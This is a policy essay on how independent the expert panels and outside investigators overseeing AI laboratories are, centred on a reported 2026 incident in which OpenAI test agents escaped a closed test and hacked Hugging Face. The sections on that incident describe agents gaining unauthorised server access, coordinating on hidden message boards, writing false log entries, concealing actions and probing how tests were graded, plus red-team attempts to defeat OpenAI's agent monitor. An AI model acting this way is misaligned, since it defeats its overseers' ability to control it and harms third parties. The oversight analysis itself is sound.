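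The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident had shaken even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who then said developers might have to pace their progress.

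The letter is good evidence that laboratory staff can acknowledge serious risks in their own work and ask for outside control over it. Over a thousand people signed it, including many whose salaries depend on rapid progress. A panel that excluded all laboratory staff would exclude those who signed the letter.

The open letter from frontier laboratory employees is much weaker evidence that they would criticise their employers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post published the next day, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the letter as companies, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her employer. The letter also asked for tools that governments might later use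 on every company at once, so it did not ask any laboratory to accept a loss that its rivals would escape.

Even so, many signatories were cautious. In the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the 1,134, nearly one in four, are anonymous. They may have had different reasons, such as avoiding attention online. But a panel member who said that a named laboratory had misread its safety tests would take a greater risk than any of them.

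Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees came closer to challenging their employers in another letter. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they urged limits on military uses of AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement with the US Department of War that Anthropic had rejected. The signatories mainly accused the government of pressuring the companies, but they were also asking their employers to turn down business.

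Both letters are about policy, which an employee can discuss without revealing anything confidential. A reviewer's job is to examine particular evidence and say whether it supports a particular decision. The General Electric engineers who reported the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom came much closer to doing this, even though their employer depended on the nuclear industry.

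## Official scientific panels on AI and their independence rules

Three official expert bodies on AI have taken different approaches to scientists who work for AI companies. The International AI Safety Report takes comments from companies, but none of its listed writers works for a frontier laboratory. The United Nations seats company employees on its panel and asks them to disclose their interests. The European Union bars employees of AI providers from the panel that helps it enforce its AI Act.

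### The International AI Safety Report

The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. The first edition came out in January 2025, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026. The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but makes no policy recommendations.

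Governments nominate the members of the *International AI Safety Report*'s Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members for the second edition. In July 2025, the UK government's notice on the report listed both professors and officials. The British nominee was the chief scientific adviser of the ministry responsible for AI. Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer, so governments can choose company executives. The United States nominated a lawyer from its Department of Commerce, but by February 2026 the country was missing from the published list of nominating countries, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back this edition.

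The chair chooses who writes the report, and the nominees do not write it. This follows rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) that date from the first edition. The second edition had more than 30 writers from universities, research institutes and non-profits, and none listed a frontier laboratory as an employer.

Companies take part at the review stage. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the government nominees, a group of senior academic advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society review a consolidated draft. Bengio and colleagues thank 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and about 30 civil society organisations. The writers consider all the reviewers' comments and use them "where appropriate".

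The 2024 rules gave the chair the final decision on the report's scope and wording. If the government nominees could not agree, he would decide, and any who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The second edition says that the writers, under Bengio's leadership, "jointly had full discretion" over the content and that he has ultimate responsibility for it. Neither document lets a government or a company veto a sentence. The UK has some practical influence because its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat together with Mila, a research institute Bengio founded, and under the 2024 rules the secretariat coordinates edits after the nominees comment.

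The report's table of contents lists no appendix of comments, so readers cannot easily tell what the companies asked for or whether a laboratory persuaded the writers to soften a passage. The list of contributors includes their employers but not their grants or shares, although under the 2024 rules reports should be transparent about contributors' interests. To check the writers' ties, readers would have to search patents and funding statements, as Krimsky and Schwab did for the crops panel.

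### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in its resolution of 26 August, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel must publish one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add briefs on particular subjects. Its reports should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

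To fill the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, the Secretary-General had to hold an open call for candidates and recommend 40 of them to the General Assembly. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the Particle.news summary *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*.

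Every candidate had to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not exclude anyone over a disclosed interest, and it does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. The UN's *Panel Members* lists employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank, as well as the founder of Alibaba Cloud, who now directs a Chinese laboratory. None of the biographies mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic.

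The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the UN. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote. Particle.news reported that the United States had requested it and argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. It also attributed Ukraine's abstention to the Russian nominee's links to state institutions. The nominee, Andrei Neznamov, works for Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Two Americans serve on the panel despite their government's vote.

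The panel published a preliminary report by early July. On 21 September it released its first thematic brief, about AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing by OpenAI. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release, summarises the findings. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating uncertainty about that risk as reassurance.

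This came only two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident. However, the panel's mandate is to assess existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to a company's records. The panel presumably had to work from what OpenAI and other investigators were willing to release.

The brief also shows how awkward it is to seat company staff, since employees of Google DeepMind and Meta belong to a panel that judged a competitor. They might be too harsh on a rival, or too gentle because their own company could be judged next. There is no sign that either happened, and the other members could have objected, but readers cannot tell whether anyone stayed out of the discussion.

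Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden had raised the general problem in July. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, pointed out that the panel named its funders but not the amounts or conditions. The funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor whose money comes from the technology sector. Nor had the panel published its members' declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts such declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommended publication as well as a committee with rules on when members must step aside. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture. (Dignum had served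 on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.)

They also criticised the preliminary report for relying heavily on developers' figures for its claims about what AI can do, even though it warned that developers often assess the safety of their own systems. They further objected that it presented a broad consensus, noting only that "no member endorses every point". The Safety Report's 2024 rules at least let government nominees record disagreement in a footnote.

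The other concern is government influence. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and Tucker and colleagues found it unclear whether they would filter the UN panel's work similarly. The 2025 resolution includes no such approval step, but it leaves the panel dependent on voluntary contributions and lets the General Assembly reconsider its mandate after about two years. Governments that disliked a report could therefore cut the panel's funding or mandate, even if they could not edit the report's text.

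### Who may sit on the EU panel

The EU's scientific panel has the strictest rules. Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires its members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the details. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, an expert may not be employed by a provider or "in a contractual relationship" with one at any time during the term of office. Members' declarations of interest are public.

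The European Commission announced its search for members of the scientific panel in June 2025. Its call for applications set the size of the panel at 60 and required at least four-fifths of the members to come from EU states or closely associated countries (European Commission, 2025). The Commission accepted at most three nationals of any one country and, among equally qualified candidates, preferred the less represented gender. It appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair. The members from outside the EU include two Americans, two Canadians and two Britons.

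According to the European Commission, most members work at universities and the rest at public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. The Commission posts members' biographies and declarations of interest online, so outsiders can compare the declarations with other records. They cannot do this with the National Academies' forms, which are confidential.

The ban on contracts leaves gaps. It applies only during the term, so a researcher could leave a laboratory shortly before joining the panel and return afterwards. The wording that Agence Europe quotes does not mention shares, although Article 68's general requirement of independence ought to cover a large holding. The ban is also less clear about an expert who has no contract with a laboratory but whose employer does, as might happen at an organisation that tests models for laboratories.

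The Commission appointed a separate Advisory Forum at the same time, which includes companies along with universities and civil society, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The forum advises on matters such as technical standards.

### What a qualified alert can set in motion

Unlike the other two bodies, the EU panel can formally ask a regulator to look into a particular model. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It can do so when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, whose providers have extra duties.

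Suppose some members learn that a new model can switch off the software its developer uses to monitor it. They set out the facts, their reasons for concern and whom to contact at the company. The European Commission's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel to vote for the alert, or 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The panel then sends the alert through a secure channel that the AI Office provides.

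Article 90 allows the Commission to use its powers to look into an alert but does not oblige it to. The Commission must inform the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, before it does so. It will probably start by asking the provider for documents and other information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and a deadline, and a provider that sends incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

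The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts, such as panel members, to test it. Appointing panel members would make good use of scarce expertise, but those who voted for an alert might then be testing whether it was justified.

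If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 allows the Commission to require the provider to reduce the risk. The Commission can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before doing so, it can discuss voluntary commitments with the provider and make them binding. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

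These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office could not yet have investigated or fined a provider of a general-purpose model in response to an alert in June or July.

There is no public sign that the panel has sent an alert, but alerts go through a secure channel, so it could have sent one without the public knowing. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The members also discussed AI systems that help to build their successors and how well people can still monitor models. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions this meeting but no alert. The panel met again on 23 November, for the first time in person, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel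 holds second regular meeting*.

The Commission has not waited for one. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about model security, independent external testing and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models, among others. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the laboratory incidents as a test of whether the EU would enforce its rules.

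The Commission can therefore open an investigation without an alert, but an alert would matter more if the Commission were hesitating for political reasons. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that researchers and civil society groups had urged the Commission to use its new powers with resolve. President Trump, meanwhile, had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. A reasoned alert from a majority of independent scientists would give the Commission a technical basis for acting against an American laboratory. It would also make inaction harder to defend, but only if someone outside the Commission knew about the alert. Otherwise it could achieve as little as INPO's accurate but private warnings to Philadelphia Electric.

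### Whose conduct the panels judge

The Safety Report and the UN panel assess the state of knowledge, while the EU panel can trigger official action against a named company. This difference helps justify the EU's stricter rules. A biased paragraph in a research survey may mislead readers, but other scientists can correct it. The EU panel votes on alerts, and a biased vote could protect a dangerous model or expose a competitor to an investigation. The distinction is not absolute, because the UN panel's brief was about a single incident at one company, but no legal procedure followed from that brief.

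None of the three panels reviews the conduct of a public AI authority. The EU panel comes closest because it works with a regulator every day, but it helps the AI Office instead of judging it. Its tasks are to warn of risks, advise on methods and on which models need extra rules, and support market surveillance. In Bovens's terms it is an adviser rather than a forum, because the AI Office does not have to appear before it and justify having closed a case. If the panel did take on that job, it would be a problem that the Commission chooses its members, since the authority under review would be picking its own reviewers.

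The three bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including Bengio, appear in the second Safety Report as writers, advisers or reviewers. At least four of the UN panel's 40 members also had a role in the Safety Report, as chair, senior advisers or India's nominee.

This overlap saves effort and is unsurprising in a small field, but it makes agreement among the three panels weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate groups. Tucker and colleagues thought the overlap may have influenced the UN panel's preliminary report, whose emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen its priorities. A rule against company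 contracts does not address shared assumptions of this kind.

### Hearing company experts without seating them

A strict independence rule may exclude the people who understand the systems best, since the EU panel cannot include anyone who still works for a frontier laboratory. The Commission lists testing, cybersecurity, risk assessment and the measurement of computing power among the panel members' areas of expertise, but does not mention experience of training the largest models. Without that experience, a panel might misunderstand why a model behaved as it did and send an alert about a harmless fault, or miss a serious one.

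Panels usually handle this by hearing such people as witnesses without making them members. The 1978 reactor panel did this, as National Academies committees do, and the UN panel may consult outside experts informally. A panel investigating a training run could question the engineer who ran it about the model without letting him draft its conclusions or vote on them. It could publicly disclose his employer and any shares he holds, and ask him to leave before the members discuss his evidence. It could then put the same questions to an engineer at a rival laboratory or a former employee of the first engineer's laboratory.

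The crops panel could have heard its six members with apparent conflicts as witnesses. The main weakness of this arrangement is that the other members would have had to understand the evidence well enough to write the technical chapters themselves. Members who cannot follow a witness's explanation will either leave it out or copy it, in which case the witness has in effect written the passage.

Witnesses have other drawbacks. They answer only the questions they are asked, and a panel with no experience of large training runs may not think of the right ones. They also leave before the panel deliberates, so they can't correct a wrong conclusion as an expert member could. The panel could catch some of these mistakes by sending witnesses the factual passages to correct, much as WANO's teams check their facts with plant staff every day. It would have to keep its conclusions out of that exchange,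 or the check would turn into a negotiation over them.

A laboratory's employees may also be bound by confidentiality clauses or come with answers that the company's lawyers have prepared. The EU panel has an advantage over the UN panel and the Safety Report, which depend on goodwill, because Article 91 lets it ask the Commission to demand information it needs for its work. But the Commission addresses its request to the company, which decides who writes the reply. Engineers who disagree with their managers need another way to reach the panel, and some assurance that they will not lose their jobs for talking to it.

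Former staff could fill part of the remaining gap. The EU's ban on employment and contracts covers only a member's term, so someone who has left a laboratory and sold her shares can sit on the panel if nothing else compromises her independence. She could tell her colleagues what to ask and recognize evasive answers.

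## Outside investigators and embedded evaluators at AI laboratories in 2026

The EU's scientific panel can ask the Commission to demand a laboratory's records, but the outsiders who investigated OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had no such recourse and saw only what the company agreed to show them. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. On 26 August it published a technical report on the incident. The same day METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published the findings of three investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also describes the terms on which OpenAI gave the investigators access, so readers can judge how independent they were.

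Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist, but he did this work under contract to METR. The two organisations therefore produced one set of conclusions, which should not count as two separate confirmations.

### What OpenAI asked them to investigate

OpenAI invited the two organisations and limited the dates they would cover, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). They reached an agreement on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI first linked its agents to the attack. METR had published its own proposals for such investigations on 28 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would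 conduct or at least review these investigations, which would try to establish what drove the misbehaviour and how training produced it.

The agreement with OpenAI was narrower. It set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. The first six closely matched METR's proposals, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

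The investigation's scope excluded three topics that METR had proposed: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned remedies.

OpenAI's extra question was fair, since the company had found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. But the question directed attention to a test that other people had designed, while most of the excluded topics concerned OpenAI's training and management. Japan's government had similar control over the scope of the IAEA's review in 2007.

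OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read were from 7 July or later. This period excluded related behaviour during training in May and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an important internal server that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. The investigators' evidence supported the second date, but they had no mandate to check the first.

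Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the investigation of a plane crash in this way (Fortune, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

The visit was originally planned for two days on site at the end of July. OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August to clear up how it had assembled the data, and again on 15 and 16 August to examine more of the data.

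For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning. It had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that can miss agents that behaved in ways nobody thought to search for. The investigators pointed out this gap in their second draft. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main unauthorised message board. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 distinct transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

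They also tested whether the data was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Schillemans's Dutch board members had no comparable way to find out what they were missing.

The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request what they wanted. They could not run the model behind most of the activity, though OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming.

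The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself played a minor part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues warned that the agents were often unreliable and hard to check. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, pointed to a footnote about this. An analysis agent had failed to make clear that an action it described was malicious and deceptive, and a second agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators had no specific evidence that either agent had done so intentionally. Reviewers who need a company's own model to read its records depend on that company in a way that INPO's teams never depended on a power plant.

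### Payment and the right to edit

METR does not accept payment from laboratories for assessments of this kind, and it took none from OpenAI. It accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000. On 14 August METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. The free use was worth less than 1 percent of that, so it probably gave OpenAI little financial influence over METR.

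Control over the text is a bigger concern. OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other information that was not already public. It also limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. The private version they gave the company had more than 100 quotations, and they paraphrased some of the rest in the published version.

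The investigators stated at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This statement is a useful safeguard, because they would have had to drop or change it if OpenAI had insisted on an important deletion without letting them mention it.

OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidential information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote they explained that METR's work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They still stood by their substantive claims.

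Few reviewers admit this so plainly. WANO's team leaders also softened their reports, but did not disclose this in the reports to plant owners. The investigators' numbers are probably sound, since they explained at length how they had reached them and where they could be wrong. The admission suggests that bias is more likely in which findings came first and how alarming they sounded, because the company had more chance to influence those choices.

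### Where the company's account differed

OpenAI drew on the investigators' work in writing its own technical report. The investigators had no mandate to confirm that report's contents and did not see it before publication, so they could not respond to its claims.

The two accounts agree on the basic events but differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI described the agents as trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be marked. Hiding the answers better would help prevent the first problem but do much less about the second.

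The two accounts also differ on whether the records are reliable. OpenAI wrote that the agents' attempts at tampering had not affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The investigators found false entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7 percent, although all were small, obvious tests. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs. A joint review of the two drafts would have settled whether it did.

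OpenAI called the incident an "outlier scenario" that came from a rare combination of events. The investigators could not test this because the agreement excluded the question of a wider pattern. But several OpenAI researchers had told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and OpenAI's report records similar behaviour in training that month. This earlier behaviour is hard to reconcile with the word "outlier", even if the scale of the July attack was new.

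OpenAI also claimed that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the dangerous behaviour. This was probably the most important claim for its customers, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check it. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped OpenAI validate its main findings about the breach, but it was working for OpenAI and assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

OpenAI itself nevertheless disclosed the most embarrassing facts about management. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the same test. The on-call responders advised no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, made some fixes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The events that led to the attack on Hugging Face began the next day. OpenAI conceded that,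 with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objected that the company's report quoted almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees' reasoning. Readers of the technical report learn that the responders let the test continue, but very little about why. The outside investigators were on site and could have asked the responders if the agreement had covered it. At Peach Bottom, INPO eventually read the utility's interview notes and traced the problems to head office, but no outsider had a published mandate to do that at OpenAI.

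### What changed at OpenAI, and who caused it

OpenAI took its main emergency measures before the investigators arrived. It stopped the test on 20 July and blocked it from running again. By 23 July it had shut down the work using the model family mainly responsible, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model at issue and models derived from it. Its board's Safety and Security Committee was already overseeing the review, according to OpenAI (2026).

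The company announced longer-term plans in the same technical report, on 26 August, for security, monitoring, incident response and training models to behave as intended. For example, staff should now pause an activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a severe alert. This looks like a direct response to the decision of 27 June, which the investigators had no mandate to examine. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already slowed its frontier development by the time the reports came out. None of these measures can be confidently traced to the outside report.

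The investigators changed both the evidence and what the public knew. OpenAI compiled a much fuller set of transcripts because they had objected to the first, and it acknowledged that their assessment had informed its own analysis. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) led with their finding that about 700 agents had joined the attack, whereas people had previously believed that one or two had.

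The US Senate took up some of the questions that the agreement had excluded. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 9 September and asked for replies by 24 September. Capitol Releases (2026) carried a senator's letter with the same deadline, which asked for a list of all incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. Senator Josh Hawley planned an investigation by a Senate subcommittee on disaster management and sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Hawley cited "new, disturbing evidence", according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Some of that evidence came from OpenAI itself, so the outside report was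 not the only reason for the Senate's interest.

The investigators also had a more direct route to legislators. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that Cotra would help brief senators on 16 September. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident two weeks later.

In October METR and Redwood published something closer to an inspection of the remedies. One employee from each spent three weeks trying to defeat the internal system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities. In August OpenAI had claimed that its current monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The October findings do not disprove this, but they show how valuable it is to have outsiders test such claims. OpenAI may have agreed to the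 work because of the August report, pressure from senators or a promise it had made in the meantime about permanent evaluators.

### From visits to standing access

That promise followed *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He proposed embedding third-party evaluators in the laboratories. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to doing this on its own and that Altman had pledged OpenAI would match it.

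The idea of embedding evaluators built on existing practice. In the spring, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). An embedded evaluator would add continuity. Someone who had been at OpenAI since May might have connected the early warnings, or at least asked why the tests were resuming in July.

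Under a voluntary pledge, the laboratory decides whom to admit. The contract determines what the evaluator may see and publish, and the main penalty for breaking the pledge is bad publicity. An evaluator who works in the same building as the staff for a year may come to share their assumptions, as a resident engineer at a power plant might.

By 5 November METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report as well as the October test at OpenAI. These examinations were regular and fairly deep, but METR carried them out as a series of assignments rather than from a permanent post with its own right of access.

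On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that provided for an external auditor. The Associated Press described the accord as voluntary, so it imposes no legal penalty on a company that ignores its auditor. The term "auditor" also suggests a more limited job than METR's. An auditor can confirm that staff followed a company's procedures, as those who let the test continue on 27 June may have done, without assessing whether the procedures were any good.

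State legislation can go further by requiring reviews, even at laboratories that have never signed a pledge. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, and California's AB 1405 with a registry of auditors. The effect of a mandatory audit would depend on who appointed the auditor, what records the auditor could demand, whether anyone else could read the findings, and what the penalty was for refusing. If the laboratory chose and paid its auditor, the auditor would have a stronger financial reason to be lenient than METR, which takes no fee.

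A state could keep a registry of auditors, require those on it to disclose their funding and any past jobs at laboratories, and remove those who concealed a conflict of interest. But registration does not give an auditor access to a laboratory, so a registry is most useful if laboratories must also admit someone from it.

### Could an evaluator publish against a laboratory's wishes?

One commenter on LessWrong argued that nobody should call the Hugging Face report independent in any sense, because OpenAI could remove text it disliked and could refuse to invite METR and Redwood next time. The commenter also said that OpenAI got credit for openness without accepting the scrutiny of an independent investigation, but praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Another reader welcomed the report despite its limits, because the alternative was an account from the company alone.

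The investigators' main reply is that they disclosed the terms, stood by their findings and got much better data by going back. They thought the exercise set an excellent precedent. It may well have, but its terms let the company edit the result, and future investigators will find it harder to refuse a condition that METR accepted.

METR has also published conclusions that laboratories probably did not welcome. In its risk report, it found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to begin operating on a small scale without human knowledge. In a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra went further than the joint report and called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. She said she was not speaking for her employer or her fellow investigators. These examples show that evaluators can publish unwelcome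 opinions and keep working with laboratories, but neither shows an evaluator publishing a fact that a laboratory wanted to keep private.

Laboratories have good reasons to withhold some facts. A detailed account of a security flaw can help attackers, and an evaluator's own systems may be vulnerable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its infrastructure, though it believed they had not reached sensitive information. These risks justify giving laboratories a veto over technical details, but not a say in emphasis and tone.

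A better contract would limit redactions to named categories, such as security flaws and trade secrets, and let a neutral person settle disputes. The evaluator could also deposit a draft with that person before the laboratory saw it. If critics later suspected that the company had weakened the findings, the neutral person could compare the draft with the published report. Lewis's reactor panel did something loosely similar in 1978 when it printed its correspondence and von Hippel's dissent.

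Evaluators need separate rules for staff who move to or from laboratories. METR refuses fees, but an investigator could still hope for a job at the laboratory she is investigating. Evaluators could publish which of their staff have worked at a laboratory, and bar staff from joining a laboratory for about a year after reviewing it. The second rule would lose them some recruits, because laboratories are the obvious next employer in the field.

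The most convincing evidence would be a dispute in which an evaluator published a damaging finding alongside the laboratory's objection, and the laboratory let the same evaluator back in the following year. If the laboratory hired a friendlier evaluator instead, that would also be informative, provided outsiders learned why.

Fortune responded to the Hugging Face case with a more radical proposal, a regulator with the power to investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. An investigator with those powers would not have to worry about being invited back. The regulator would still have to find people who can make sense of a thousand agent transcripts, and some of the few who have done it work for METR and Redwood.

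## What outside experts could check in an AGI authority

An AGI authority would have its own testers, security staff and incident investigators. Outside reviewers would check their work, much as an IAEA team checks a nuclear regulator's, and would examine a laboratory's models mainly to see whether the authority had judged them properly. The reviewers could settle many questions about this work from the evidence, but not the authority's biggest decisions, because people can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about those.

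### What reviewers could judge

Suppose the authority is barred from licensing any model that can break out of a closed test. Its staff test a new model, see that it fails to break out, and grant the licence. Reviewers could check how hard the staff tried to get the model to break out, since a model that fails with three attempts and no tools might succeed with a hundred attempts and hacking software. They could also look for test questions that leaked into the training data, repeat some of the tests, and find out whether the model behaved better when it could tell it was being tested. If the staff made a mistake, the reviewers could show where, as the 1978 panel did with the control rods.

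Reviewers could best check security by hiring specialists to try to steal a copy of a model from the authority or from a laboratory it had licensed. A successful theft would prove that the defences were too weak. They could still be too weak if the attempt failed, because a hostile state could spend far more time and money than the specialists, and could bribe someone.

Reviewers could use an incident's timestamps to establish when a monitor raised an alarm, when someone with the power to stop the work learned of it, and when the work stopped. They could then ask the people involved to explain any delay, which the outside investigators at OpenAI had no mandate to do.

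Outside experts need the least knowledge of AI to check whether the authority followed its own rules. Suppose the authority has issued 200 licences and skipped a required test for 20 of them. Reviewers who pick 40 files at random have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20. They lose that assurance if the authority picks the files.

Passing all of these checks would show that the authority was competent, but it could still be doing harm if its rules were bad, for instance if they allowed risks the public would never knowingly accept.

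### What expertise cannot settle

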